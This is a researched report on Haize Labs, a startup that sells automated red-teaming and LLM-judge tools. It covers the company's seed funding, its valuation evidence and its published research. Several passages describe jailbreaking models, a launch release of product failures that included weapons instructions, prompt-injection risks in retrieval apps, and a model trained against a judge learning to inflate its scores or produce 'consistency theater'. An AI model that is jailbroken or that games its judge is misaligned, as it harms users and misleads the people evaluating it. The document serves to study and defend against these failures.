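# Haize Labs' Seed Funding for Automated Red-Teaming of Language Models

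## Haize Labs and the testing it sold

Haize Labs, a New York startup, built software to find failures in language models before users or attackers did. In 2024 it raised a seed round, its first substantial money from professional investors. The venture capital firm General Catalyst led the round, which raised $12.5 million at a valuation of about $100 million, according to the news items in Simplify's *Haize Labs*, a company profile on a jobs site. In September 2026 Beacon Software, a Toronto holding company that buys software firms, bought Haize Labs on undisclosed terms, as Dina reported in *‘No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500’* (2026).

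### The founders and the founding date

Leonard Tang, Richard Liu and Steve Li founded the company. They had been classmates at Harvard, according to Global Village Space's *Haize Labs*, which draws on an interview Tang gave to the technology site VentureBeat. Tang, the chief executive, studied mathematics and computer science. His student research covered computational neuroscience, mathematical reasoning and adversarial robustness, which is how well a model withstands inputs designed to fool it. Stanford admitted him to its doctoral programme in computer science, but he chose to start a company, according to AI Engineer's *Leonard Tang*, a conference speaker profile. In eMerge Americas' *Leonard Tang* (2026), he says he "dropped out of, before starting, a Stanford PhD". The three founders had published 15 machine learning papers between them by the time they left college, according to *Unveiling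 Vulnerabilities*, an unsigned and undated web article that seems to be a rewrite of a Washington Post story from June 2024.

Haize Labs probably began operating in early 2024, although AI Engineer's *Haize Labs* and the investment firm Soma Capital's portfolio entry, also titled *Haize Labs*, say it began in 2023. The company's job advertisement *Software Engineer, Full Stack* refers to its "inception in 2024", and Dina also writes that Tang started it that year. The earliest post on the company's blog is dated 10 January 2024. *Unveiling Vulnerabilities* describes the company as five months old, which would also point to January if the article does follow the Post's June story. The founders may have begun work or registered the company some months earlier, which would explain the 2023 date, but none of these sources cites a company filing.

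### Why language models are hard to test

A conventional program has a limited number of fields and buttons, and a patient tester can cover most of what users will do with them. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, accepts any text that a person can type. Haize Labs called the space of possible language "combinatorially infinite" in a blog post of April 2024. Models read text as fragments called tokens, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000²⁰ different inputs of just twenty tokens. That is about 10⁹⁴, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nearly all of these inputs are gibberish, but the meaningful ones are still far too numerous to test one by one. Conversations add more possibilities, because the model's answer can depend on what the user wrote ten messages earlier.

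Tang's main concern, according to AI Engineer, is that a small change in wording, context or audio can produce very different behaviour, even in an application that has passed its existing tests. He calls this brittleness. It makes the size of the input space matter more, because a tester cannot try one example of each kind of input and trust the rest.

It undermines the usual way of checking such an application, which is to run a fixed set of questions with approved answers (engineers call it a golden dataset). Suppose a company puts 1,000 typical questions to its chatbot and gets no bad reply. A statistical rule of thumb holds that after *n* random trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. About three replies in a thousand could therefore still be bad, or 3,000 a month for a chatbot that gives a million replies a month. The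 rule also assumes that the test questions are a fair sample of what users will type, which they are not when someone is deliberately trying to break the system.

The output is also hard to check. In *Fuzzing in the GenAI Era*, a talk to software engineers, Tang (2025) pointed out that these applications produce unstructured text whose quality is partly subjective. A program can check a sum more easily than it can check whether a reply to an angry customer was accurate and within company policy.

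Some people deliberately cause failures with jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In May 2024, a month before Haize Labs' public launch, UK AISI, the British government's institute for testing AI, reported on five models from major developers. All five were "highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks", and some gave harmful answers even when nobody had tried to get around their safeguards. The problem persisted into mid-2026, when AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* cited research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of forbidden requests, in two out of four leading models.

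### Automated red-teaming and "haizing"

Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail so that its developers can fix the failures. People can do it by hand. Sherwood News' *The crash test dummies for new AI models* described how OpenAI assembled dozens of experts in fields such as biological weapons, disinformation and healthcare, and asked them to get unreleased models to misbehave. One tested five or six versions of a single model, GPT-4o, over three months. Another described the OpenAI staff in charge as "a bunch of very busy people trying to do infinite work". Tang also objected that manual work takes a long time and exposes the people who do it to traumatising material.

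In automated red-teaming, software writes and runs the test inputs in a loop. For example, an airline may require that its chatbot never offer a discount the airline does not give. (Air Canada's chatbot did offer one, and *Unveiling Vulnerabilities* cites the case as a reason for rising concern about AI safety.) The developers first state the requirement. The software then generates many test inputs, written as customers who are polite, furious or vague, and who ask in one line or at the end of a long exchange. It runs the chatbot on each input and scores every reply against the requirement, often using an LLM judge, a second language model that marks the output of the first. The scores guide the next batch, so that more of the tests target areas where failure looks likely. When the chatbot fails, the developers can rewrite its instructions, retrain the model, or add a guardrail, a filter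 that checks inputs or outputs while the system is in use. The software then reruns the inputs that failed, to confirm the repair, and tries new ones, because repairing one failure can cause another.

AI Engineer describes Haize Labs' method in much the same terms, as simulating inputs, scoring the results against the specific application's requirements, and directing the search toward likely failures. By May 2025 the company was selling these stages as parts of one platform. Haize Labs (2025) named them Judge, Haize, Monitor and Robustify on its home page.

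The usefulness of the results depends heavily on the judge. If ten of 10,000 replies break the rule, a judge that catches nine of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the good replies will miss one real failure and leave the developers with about 109 flagged replies, of which 100 are false alarms. The rarer the failures, the larger the share of false alarms. A company that sells automated testing therefore has to be good at two separate things, finding bad behaviour and recognising it, and Tang covered both in his 2025 talk.

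Haize Labs called this kind of continuous testing "haizing", which its job advertisement defined as "rigorously, proactively, and continuously fuzz-testing" applications built on language models. In fuzz testing, an established software practice, a tool feeds a program many varied inputs, often random ones, to see which of them break it. Halide's *Fuzz testing* explains that the fuzz tests for Halide, a programming language for image processing, find edge cases that are hard to catch with ordinary hand-written tests. Tang also drew on property-based testing, in which the developer states a property that must hold for every input, such as the airline's rule about discounts, and the software looks for an input that violates it.

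The analogy with fuzz testing holds for generating inputs but is weaker beyond that. A conventional program that crashes has clearly failed, but a language model can give ruinous advice in grammatical sentences and keep running. Failures are also harder to reproduce. Halide's tool prints the random seed of each run so that a developer can reproduce any failure exactly. Language models commonly choose their words with some randomness, so the same input may fail on one run and pass on the next. Haize Labs adopted fuzz testing's wide, continuous search but had to build its own scoring.

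Fortune's *AI security risks are in the spotlight* (2025) reported that Sven Cattell, who founded the AI Village at the hacker convention Def Con, called red-teaming "B.S." He argues that a small team, whether at Microsoft or at a government agency, will always overlook some use of a model, so "unknown unknowns" remain after any test. Automation partly addresses this problem, because software can try far more phrasings and situations than a small team can, including some that nobody on the team had thought of. But people still write the requirements that the judge applies, so the software will not score for a kind of harm that nobody has thought of, and a clean result from haizing is evidence only about the failures somebody decided to look for.

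### The public launch in June 2024

Haize Labs had been publishing for several months before the press covered it. In February 2024, it worked with the AI company Hugging Face to release a leaderboard that ranked models by their resistance to red-teaming. It launched publicly in June, with coverage in The Washington Post and, on 20 June, in VentureBeat.

According to Best of AI's *Haize Labs is using algorithms to jailbreak leading AI models* (2024), a summary of the VentureBeat article, Haize Labs' product was the Haizing Suite, a set of algorithms that probed models for weaknesses. Selected users could try a beta version for free. The company sold services and subscription software to model developers and to businesses that build applications on the models. By the time of the article, it had jailbroken dozens of models, which between them handled text, audio, images, video and code.

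For the launch, the founders released a collection of failures they had found in well-known products, including ChatGPT, the image generator Dall-E and the video generator Pika. Many of the tools produced violent or sexual content, gave instructions for chemical and biological weapons, or helped to automate cyberattacks, according to *Unveiling Vulnerabilities*. Haize Labs alerted the makers and put the vulnerabilities on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The release was good publicity and proved that the failures existed. But buyers would also want to know how often the failures occur and whether one product is safer than another, and they can't learn either from a collection of failures.

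Tang described Haize Labs as an "independent third-party stress tester" and wanted it to become a "Moody's for AI", with public safety ratings for widely used models. He told Sherwood News that he and his co-founders had started the company partly because they felt they could not take the leading laboratories' claims about their own safety at face value. He thought models needed a tester who was "totally divorced from any sort of conflict of interest".

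The comparison with Moody's also suggests a conflict of interest, which Tang perhaps did not intend. Moody's earns much of its money from the issuers of the bonds it rates, and critics have long blamed this for generous ratings, especially after the 2008 financial crisis. Haize Labs was in a similar position from the start, because its early client was Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models and one of the laboratories that an independent rater would have to rate. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was one of the outside voices in *Unveiling Vulnerabilities* who wanted more organisations to examine AI systems. Testing paid for by a developer can still be good, since a developer that pays to hear about its faults in private has good reason to want them found. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's work on adversarial robustness, called the testing "extremely valuable" in a testimonial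 on Haize Labs' home page. But publishing a grade for a developer is a different job, and it is harder to do when that developer is a paying client.

### How a seed round works

Research of this kind costs money well before it earns any. Haize Labs offered a software engineer $150,000 to $325,000 a year in an undated job advertisement, so ten such engineers would cost $1.5 million to $3.25 million a year before computing costs. Startups usually cover the gap by selling shares, and the seed round is the first substantial sale to professional investors. One of them, the lead investor, negotiates the terms and usually puts in the most money, and the others generally join on the same terms. The lead makes its offer in a term sheet, a short and mostly non-binding document that lawyers later turn into contracts. The term that attracts the most attention is the valuation, which can be stated in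 two ways. The pre-money valuation is the agreed value of the company before the investment, and the post-money valuation is that figure plus the new money. If investors put $2 million into a company at a pre-money valuation of $8 million, the post-money valuation is $10 million and they own 20% of it. If the pre-money valuation were $10 million, the same $2 million would buy 2/12, or about 16.7%. Readers therefore cannot work out the investors' share from a press report that doesn't specify which valuation it gives. Both figures are based on the price of a minority of the shares, which often carry special rights, such as the right to get the investors' money back before the founders receive anything if another company buys the business. Neither figure means that anyone has offered to pay that much for the whole company.

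## What is documented about the seed round

The $12.5 million amount and $100 million valuation reported for the round come from separate news items published two years apart. 36Kr, a Chinese technology news site, reported the valuation on 11 September 2024. DevCuration, a site that tracks startup funding, reported the amount on 18 September 2026 in an article about the sale to Beacon. Simplify carries both items on its profile of Haize Labs, the first only as a one-paragraph summary. Both name General Catalyst as the lead investor. The 36Kr summary gives no amount, and DevCuration wrote that no primary source it had reviewed disclosed a verified valuation, so the description "$12.5 million at $100 million" combines figures from two reports.

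### The amount and the lead investor

DevCuration wrote that Haize Labs' "recruiting materials" described a $12.5 million seed round led by General Catalyst, and also mentioned Batch 4 of AI Grant, a programme that funds young AI companies. It did not identify the materials.

Haize Labs' surviving job advertisements do not contain the statement. The advertisement for a full-stack engineer lists several backers but no amount, round or venture firm. The same is true of *Member of Technical Staff (Product Engineer)*, which was online by early 2025, and of the openings the company advertised in May 2026. DevCuration may have seen a page that the company later took down, or a document meant for candidates.

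The closest thing to a company statement is a blurb on PamPam, a map-sharing site. It is written in the company's voice ("We're facing insurmountable demand"), includes the phrase "backed by GC, $13M", and links to LinkedIn. GC is almost certainly General Catalyst, and $13 million could be $12.5 million rounded up or a total that includes smaller early investments. The blurb is undated, and someone outside the company may have copied it there.

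The figure was probably circulating before DevCuration's article. Signalbase's *Haize Labs Closes $12.5M Seed Round for AI Trust & Safety*, an undated entry in a sales database, gives the same amount without naming an investor. It was online early enough for another publisher to cite it in a table of deals that ends in the first quarter of 2026. Signalbase gives no source for the number, so it may have drawn on the same recruiting materials.

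General Catalyst could confirm its part in the round, but web searches turn up no page on which it names Haize Labs. They also turn up no Form D, the public notice that American companies usually file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) after selling shares privately. A Form D would give the amount sold and the date of the first sale, but not the valuation. Its absence from search results is only weak evidence against the round, because general search engines cover the SEC's filing database poorly and some startups use a legal exemption that doesn't require the form. A direct search of that database or of General Catalyst's full portfolio list might still settle the matter.

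The reported amount and lead investor are probably right. Two publications name the same lead investor, two give the same amount, and no source contradicts either. But no named person at Haize Labs or General Catalyst has confirmed them on the record.

### Competing offers and the valuation

Competition for the deal helps explain the price. On 29 June 2024, nine days after VentureBeat covered the launch, Business Insider reported that venture capitalists were clamouring to invest. Haize Labs had received multiple term sheets for an early-stage round, according to a summary of that report shown beside the company's job advertisement *Vertical AI Lead* on Simplify's site.

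A company with several term sheets normally signs only one, although a losing bidder sometimes takes a smaller part in the winner's round. The summary doesn't include the bidders' names, so it is unclear whether any of the losing firms became shareholders. The report does show that the founders could use competing offers to negotiate, which tends to raise the valuation and reduce the share of the company they have to sell.

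The bidding was over by September. 36Kr published a report headlined "Haize Labs Valued at $100M After 7 Months", which said the company had reached this valuation after securing new money led by General Catalyst. This account comes from a summary on Simplify that gives no source for the figure, and searches do not find 36Kr's original page. 36Kr often publishes Chinese versions of foreign technology stories, so the figure may have come from an earlier report in English, but searches find no such report and no confirmation from the company or its investors.

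36Kr's summary also does not specify whether the $100 million includes the new money. *Haize Labs for AI Agent Security*, a November 2025 blog post by the login software company WorkOS, calls the figure a "post-money valuation" but cites no source. In June 2026 NHI Mgmt Group, a computer security publisher, repeated the phrase and credited WorkOS, which adds no evidence. It also copied carelessly, crediting one Haize Labs tool with a speed-up that WorkOS had attributed to another.

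The difference matters less here than in many rounds, because the new money was small beside the valuation:

| | If $100 million is post-money | If $100 million is pre-money |
|---|---|---|
| Value before the investment | $87.5 million | $100 million |
| Value after the investment | $100 million | $112.5 million |
| Share sold for $12.5 million | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| General Catalyst's share, if it put in $10 million | 10.0% | 8.9% |

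The last row is illustrative because no source breaks the round down by investor. On either reading, the founders, employees and earlier backers kept close to 90% of the company.

Those are unusually good terms for a company less than a year old. Promptfoo, a direct competitor that sells software for red-teaming AI applications, raised a $5 million seed round in July 2024, according to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. A year later it raised $18.4 million in a Series A, the larger round that usually follows a seed, at a post-money valuation of about $85.5 million. The Series A investors therefore received about 21.5% of the company. If 36Kr's figure is right, Haize Labs had a higher valuation at its seed round than Promptfoo had at its Series A, and it sold roughly half as large a share. Investors competing for a deal at the height of interest in AI might pay that much,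 but the valuation is high enough that a single unsourced report is not enough to establish it.

### The angel money, AI Grant and the other backers

Haize Labs had already raised $1.05 million from angel investors, according to the same 36Kr summary. No source lists these investors or the amount each put in. The best clue to their names is in an early Haize Labs job advertisement, *Research Intern, Fundamental Safety Tooling for LLMs*. In it, the company wrote that it had started six months earlier, which dates the advertisement to about mid-2024, before or around the time the seed round closed.

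In that advertisement the company said it was "backed by" the founders of seven technology companies:

- Cognition and Replit, which make AI coding tools
- Hugging Face, its partner on the red-teaming leaderboard
- Weights and Biases, which makes software for tracking the training of models
- Nous, a developer of open models
- Etched, a chip designer
- Okta, which sells login software

It also listed AI and security executives from Stripe, Anduril and Netflix as backers. It said separately that professors from Carnegie Mellon and Harvard "advised" the company.

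Later advertisements merge the two groups. The one for a full-stack engineer says Haize Labs is "backed + advised by" the same seven companies' founders and by senior executives from Google, Stripe, Databricks, Robinhood and others. That phrase would be accurate whether all of these people invested or some only gave advice. The founders were probably among the angels, because the earlier wording described them as having "backed" the company, which in startup usage normally means putting in money, and used a different word for advisers. There is no way to tell whether the executives from Google, Databricks and Robinhood invested, since they appear only in the merged list.

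Even where the people named did invest, their involvement is little evidence of how closely anyone examined the business. If ten people had supplied the $1.05 million, the average investment would have been about $105,000, a modest sum for the founder of a successful technology company. Such investors often back several startups in one field. According to Sacra, Okta co-founder Frederic Kerrest invested in Promptfoo's seed round.

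AI Grant is a different kind of backer and offers standard terms. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, and the investor Daniel Gross created it. According to Granted AI, a directory of grants, each startup AI Grant accepts receives $250,000, plus $350,000 in credits for Microsoft's cloud service and $250,000 in credits from other suppliers. Such credits are useful to a company that has to run many test inputs through large models.

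Despite its name, AI Grant invests its money, using an uncapped SAFE ("simple agreement for future equity"). The investor gives the company money now in return for shares when it next sells shares at a fixed price. Many SAFEs cap the valuation used to work out how many shares the investor gets, which rewards early investors if the company's value has risen sharply. Without a cap, the investor pays roughly the same price per share as the new investors. If AI Grant's $250,000 converted at a valuation of $100 million, it would buy about 0.25% of Haize Labs.

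That assumes Haize Labs joined on the standard terms and before the seed round, and DevCuration gives no date for Batch 4. It is also unclear whether the $1.05 million reported by 36Kr includes AI Grant's cheque. The reported investments total $13.55 million if it does and $13.8 million if it doesn't, both somewhat above the $13 million in the PamPam blurb.

Some of Haize Labs' angel investors may have met the team through AI Grant. Haize Labs counts the founders of Weights and Biases and Replit as backers, and AI Grant listed the chief executives of both companies among the people associated with it on a page inviting applications for 2023. The founders were on Haize Labs' list of backers by mid-2024, but nothing shows whether their connection to the company came before or after AI Grant's.

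Two venture firms also list Haize Labs on job boards for companies they invest in. Soma Capital includes it under "Portfolio Jobs" and gives its stage as "Seed". Stage 2 Capital gives the stage as "Other". A venture firm has little reason to advertise jobs at a company it has no stake in, so Soma Capital very probably invested. The evidence for Stage 2 Capital is a little weaker, because it titles the board carrying another Haize Labs advertisement, *Product Slinger*, "Portfolio Careers" but describes the companies on it as "our network". Neither firm states how much it invested or when, so they could have joined General Catalyst's round or invested before or after it.

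The two boards describe Haize Labs in identical words, and both give 2023 as its founding year. They probably get their entries from the same supplier, in which case their agreement on the year counts as only one piece of evidence.

### Why the dates differ by more than a year

Simplify dates the round to August 2024, but New Market Pitch's *All the fundraising deals in the AI safety market*, a table of 33 deals, dates it to the last quarter of 2025.

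The evidence for the later date is weak. New Market Pitch cites only Signalbase for it, whereas for every other deal in the table it cites at least one company announcement, press release or news report. Signalbase described the $12.5 million as coming from a "recent" round and showed no date. Most likely, Signalbase added the entry in late 2025 and New Market Pitch mistook the date of the entry for the date of the deal. The error also affects New Market Pitch's total for that quarter, because Haize Labs accounts for about 9% of the $137.5 million counted.

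Press reports from 2024 suggest that the round closed that summer. On 29 June, Business Insider described the round as still open, and on 11 September, 36Kr described it as done, so the deal closed, or at least became firm enough to report, in the ten or eleven weeks between. If Haize Labs began work in January 2024, the "7 months" in 36Kr's headline would put the round in August, the month Simplify gives without citing a source.

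The best estimate for the seed round is August 2024, though the reports establish only that it took place between late June and early September 2024. The 2024 and late 2025 dates could both be right only if General Catalyst led two rounds, a first of unknown size in 2024 and a separate one of $12.5 million in late 2025. This is possible because the 36Kr summary gives no amount and DevCuration gives no date, but it is unlikely. DevCuration looked for another priced round and found none, and it called the $12.5 million a seed, which would be an odd name for a second large investment in a company already valued at $100 million. The $13 million total in the PamPam blurb also leaves almost no room for another round.

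### What the money was for

Neither the founders nor General Catalyst appears to have said publicly what the money was for. Signalbase wrote that Haize Labs would use it to scale its operations, expand its research teams and broaden its market presence. But Signalbase quoted nobody, and its description would fit almost any software startup, so it is not evidence of the company's plans.

Other young companies in the field were more open about their funding. On 15 August 2024, probably within weeks of the Haize Labs deal, Goodfire, which builds tools for examining the inner workings of AI models, announced a $7 million seed round. *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024) named the lead investor and six other firms, and said the money would go towards a larger engineering and research team and better core technology. In July, the Swiss company Lakera, which sells guardrails for chatbots, had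 announced a $20 million round led by the investment firm Atomico but kept its valuation private (Fortune, 2024). The press reported Haize Labs' valuation first, and the amount raised appeared later in databases and recruiting materials.

Haize Labs' hiring gives some idea of where the money went. In an advertisement for product engineers, the company offered $150,000 to $600,000 a year for work on a "reliability platform". The work included training models to judge outputs from small amounts of data, testing applications dynamically and spotting anomalies in applications already in use. The early hires it mentioned were an MIT PhD with more than 21,000 citations, a manager who had led a team at the monitoring company Datadog, and a quantitative analyst from the trading firm Citadel. Twenty employees at an average cost of $300,000 a year would use up $12.5 million in about 25 months, not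 counting computing costs or income from customers.

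## What the company's published research shows

Haize Labs' publications, like its hiring, shifted from attacking models towards scoring their outputs. In his 2025 talk, Tang called the firm "more of a QA company, an eval company in some sense", although the conference had put him on its security track. In 2024 the company mostly published blog posts about attacks, filters and rankings. In February 2025 it released an open library for building LLM judges, and it then began training models as judges.

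### Filters, rankings and Sphynx

The first post on Haize Labs' blog, "Content Moderation APIs are Really, Really Bad" (January 2024), criticized services that developers can use as a cheap guardrail. A developer sends the service a piece of text, and it returns a verdict on whether the text is hateful, violent or otherwise unacceptable. The post's opening example was OpenAI's service, which is free.

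*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), a later independent study, used far more data, auditing five commercial moderation services with five million queries. The services made serious errors in both directions, missing some hate speech aimed at particular groups and flagging acceptable text. A developer can't fix both problems by changing the threshold, because a stricter setting that catches more hate speech will also block more harmless text.

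In February, Haize Labs and Hugging Face released the Red-Teaming Resistance Leaderboard. Many other rankings already existed, but Haize Labs said that many attacks in the research literature were "extremely contrived" and unlikely to come from real users, and that simple, lightweight classifiers could stop most of them. A model's score on such attacks is therefore a poor predictor of the problems it will cause in use. The leaderboard favoured realistic prompts that a malicious user might type.

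A ranking also needs a rule for deciding which replies count as harmful, and a small change in that rule can reorder the table. Readers can't check the rule from the leaderboard's public page, Haize Labs' *red-teaming-resistance-benchmark* on Hugging Face. The page held four files totalling about two kilobytes, enough to display a table stored elsewhere but too little to include prompts, replies or scoring code. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) argued that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable scoring can make it impossible to compare attacks and defences fairly. The page doesn't contain enough information to judge how far that criticism applies to the leaderboard.

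In a March 2024 post on defence, Haize Labs asked what a developer should do with a set of successful attacks. It wrote that the standard approach at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta was to "bake in" defensive behaviour through safety fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of how to respond. The main alternative is a guardrail, which developers can change without retraining the model, but which has to recognise the harm by itself.

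The January and February posts can both be right about filters, although one called moderation services very bad and the other credited simple classifiers with stopping most published attacks. A contrived attack often looks unlike anything a customer would write, so a crude filter can spot it, but a harmful request in ordinary words looks much like a harmless one.

A September 2024 post with the database company MongoDB covered how to defend applications that look up a firm's documents before answering. Haize Labs identified two protections these applications lacked: control over which users can draw on which documents, and a defence against malicious instructions.

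Sphynx, an open tool from August 2024, tests hallucination detectors, which are models that check whether another model has made something up, for example by comparing its answer with a source document. It searches for inputs that lead the detector to the wrong verdict. *Verdict* (Kalra and Tang, 2025) later cited it as evidence that judges trained for one task overfit, meaning they do well on examples like those in their training data and worse on others. This kind of search can prove that a detector has weak spots, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary users will encounter them.

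The company also researched attacks, and a 2024 paper reported an 86.3% success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet on HarmBench, a public test set of harmful requests. Anthropic has replaced that model several times since, and safeguards now vary widely between developers. In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had withstood every attack it ran, while it had broken Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each.

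### Why scoring became the central problem

Software can generate thousands of test inputs, so automated red-teaming is usually limited by the judge, which decides which replies are failures. If a company runs 10,000 tests on its chatbot and 100 of the replies are real failures, a judge that catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 5% of the good replies will flag 90 real failures and 495 good replies.

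- Real failures caught: 90% of 100, or 90.
- False alarms: 5% of 9,900, or 495.
- Total alarms: 585, of which 90 (15%) are real.

Someone now has to read 585 flagged replies to find 90 failures, and another ten failures are among the replies that passed. Catching more failures would barely raise the share of alarms that are real. A judge that caught all 100 but still flagged 5% of the good replies would raise 595 alarms, 17% of them real. One that still caught only 90 but flagged 1% of the good replies would raise 189 alarms, 48% of them real.

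The example also shows why accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can mislead. This judge is right 9,495 times out of 10,000, or about 95% of the time. A useless judge that approved every reply would be right 99% of the time.

One remedy is to have a second judge recheck the 585 alarms. If it has the same error rates as the first judge and its mistakes are independent, it will confirm 81 of the real failures and about 25 of the false alarms. About 77% of the remaining alarms are then real, but nine more real failures are missed. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because two copies of the same model with the same instructions will often make the same mistake, and the second check then adds little.

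In his talk, Tang listed several weaknesses that language models have as judges. They invent reasons for their verdicts and apply even well-written rubrics inconsistently. A model's score of 5 may not be equivalent to a person's. Swapping the order of two answers often changes which one the model picks.

These errors do more damage in haizing because the scores also direct the search, which will drift towards anything the judge wrongly marks as a failure and away from failures it misses. Tang said that if the search used up its budget without finding a failure, the application was "essentially ready for production". That conclusion is only as reliable as the judge, and he asked his audience, "how do you actually QA the judge itself?"

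### How Verdict combines several judges

Verdict, the library that Kalra and Tang released in February 2025, is meant to improve judgments by using more computation for each one. The developer builds a small pipeline of model calls for debate, checking and voting, rather than asking a model once for a score.

The basic part of Verdict is a unit, usually a single call to a model. The developer writes the unit's prompt, chooses the model, and sets the scale for its answers, such as 1 to 5 or safe/unsafe. Each unit also has declared input and output formats. Verdict checks that each unit's output fits the next unit's input, so that a badly formatted reply from a small model doesn't disrupt the whole process.

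Units sit in layers, and each layer passes its results to the next. To check a chatbot's answer for invented facts, for example, Kalra and Tang built a pipeline with three stages:

1. Three judges separately assess the answer and explain their verdicts.
2. A further judge after each one checks that verdict and its explanation.
3. A final unit, which needs no model, combines the three checked results into one.

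Other arrangements use the same parts. In a debate, models argue for opposing answers over several rounds and a judge reads the transcript. In a jury, several different models score the same answer and the software averages their scores, which helps with shared mistakes. Verdict can also use the probabilities behind a score. If a model puts 60% on a score of 4 and 40% on a score of 5, an ordinary judge reports 4, but a weighted average gives 4.4, which reflects the model's uncertainty.

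Many of these ideas came from research on scalable oversight, the study of how weaker systems, or people, can supervise stronger ones. Kalra and Tang's contribution was mainly to put them into one library and test some combinations on three public benchmarks:

| Benchmark and task | Verdict | Same model, asked once | Best competing judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest: separate 200 unsafe prompts from 250 safe ones that can look alike | 96.44% | Model not named | 96.00% (o1 and GPT-4o) |
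| JudgeBench: pick the correct answer from a pair | 63.55% | 56.57% (GPT-4o) | 75.43% (o1-preview) |
| ExpertQA: decide whether an answer to an expert's question is factual | 79.17% | 64.67% (GPT-4o) | 69.91% (o1) |

The lead on XSTest is too small to mean much, since a score of 96.44% on its 450 prompts is 434 correct and 96.00% is 432. The comparison with purpose-built filters is more useful. WildGuard scored 95.11% and Llama Guard 3 scored 90.44%, so a general pipeline with no special training did at least as well.

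The JudgeBench result is better evidence for the method, because Kalra and Tang used GPT-4o throughout. Four units argued for and against the two answers, a fifth decided, and the score rose by seven percentage points over GPT-4o alone. They described the result as second only to OpenAI's o1 models, but their table also shows Claude 3.5 Sonnet slightly ahead, at 64.29%. The o1 models, which reason at length before they answer, did better without any pipeline, and o1-preview scored almost 12 points higher than Verdict.

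The largest gain was 14.5 points over GPT-4o, on ExpertQA. Kalra and Tang took the competing scores from a public leaderboard and ran only their own system, so differences in prompts or setup could account for some of the gap. They also didn't report the proportion of answers that were false. As the worked example showed, if most answers are true, a lenient judge can reach a high accuracy while missing many of the false ones.

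Haize Labs did not compare Verdict with a plain majority vote over the same number of calls in any of the three tests. The ExpertQA pipeline makes six calls for each answer while the baseline makes one, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the pipeline's structure and how much from the extra calls.

Tang claimed more in his talk than the paper supports. He said that a Verdict pipeline running on GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model, beat o1 on expert questions at less than a third of the cost. In the paper's table, the GPT-4o mini version scored 67.72%, two points below o1 but three points above the full GPT-4o, which is a respectable result for a cheap model. These models are now old, so the scores show what the technique added in early 2025 but don't establish that a pipeline would still improve on a single call to a leading model today.

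### Training models to judge

Besides using a pipeline, which leaves the underlying models unchanged, the company also trained a small model specifically for judging, using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several responses to the same task, the software gives each one a reward, and training makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely. For a judge, the reward can depend on whether it picked the answer that people had preferred.

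Tang presented the first results in 2025. The judge writes criteria for each case, then assesses the answers against them. The company's j1-micro, with 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored 80.7% on RewardBench, a test of picking the better of two answers. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o mini, both general-purpose models, scored about 80%. Tang said that an even smaller version had "similar numbers", but according to the notes published with his talk, the company's code repository lists its score as 62.35%, a much weaker result given that random guessing would score about 50%.

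*MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, March 2026) extended the approach to images. It started from the observation that models pay less and less attention to an image as they write more text about it. A judge that reasons at length before scoring may therefore hardly be using the image by the end. *MJ1* requires the judge to describe the images first, then list the claims in each answer, check those claims against its descriptions, assess both answers against the task's criteria, and only then give scores.

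Training rewarded the judge for choosing the right answer, keeping to the format, and being consistent. To test consistency, the software swapped the labels of the two answers and had the judge redo its final assessment. The judge earned the consistency reward only if it preferred the same answer both times. Before Kumar and colleagues added this reward, the judge chose the first answer about twice as often as the second, although each was right equally often. Afterwards, it chose them nearly equally often.

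Kumar and colleagues tested MJ1 on Multimodal RewardBench 2, which has four tasks with 1,000 pairs each. MJ1 averaged 77.0%, a large gain over the 58.5% of the open model they started from. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the commercial models they compared, averaged 76.3%. MJ1's lead over Gemini 3 Pro amounts to about 30 pairs in 4,000, roughly the variation that chance alone would produce. MJ1 did better at judging generated and edited images, but Gemini 3 Pro won by about three points each on visual reasoning and on conversations that mix text and images. MJ1 uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, which should make it cheap to run on thousands of test outputs.

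Most of that gain came from the training. Without training, the fixed order added 3.8 points on image editing and 1.7 on visual reasoning, in samples of 500. When Kumar and colleagues gave the untrained model the wrong images, its consistency fell below its level with a blank grey square, which suggests that the consistency measure responds to what is in the picture. They conceded that a model could in principle learn "consistency theater", producing descriptions that fit together but have nothing to do with the image, and they did not rule this out.

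### How TournO uses tournaments

A judge can also supply the reward when developers train a model for another task. If software can't check an answer directly, as with a letter to an unhappy customer, the reward has to come from a judge's opinion. GRPO, a training method, compares each draft's reward with the average for its group, so if the judge gives eight drafts of the letter 7 out of 10 each, the model learns nothing from them.

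TournO, which Haize Labs published in 2026, deals with this by making the drafts compete. AI Engineer describes it as a combination of small tournaments and individual scores. In outline, the training repeats these steps:

1. The model writes several answers to one prompt.
2. The answers meet in small tournaments, in which a judge compares them with each other.
3. Each answer gets a reward for how well it did against its rivals.
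4. The software combines that reward with a separate score for the answer on its own.
5. Training makes the answers with the higher combined rewards more likely.

Comparison helps because a judge that gives two letters the same score may still rank one above the other. But a tournament always has a winner, even when all eight letters are bad, so the individual score is needed to measure how good the letters are. A simple version of the combined reward would be *w* × (tournament result) + (1 − *w*) × (individual score), where *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. TournO adjusts the balance between the two to reduce overfitting, in which the model learns to get higher scores from the judge, for instance by writing longer letters, without getting better at the task.

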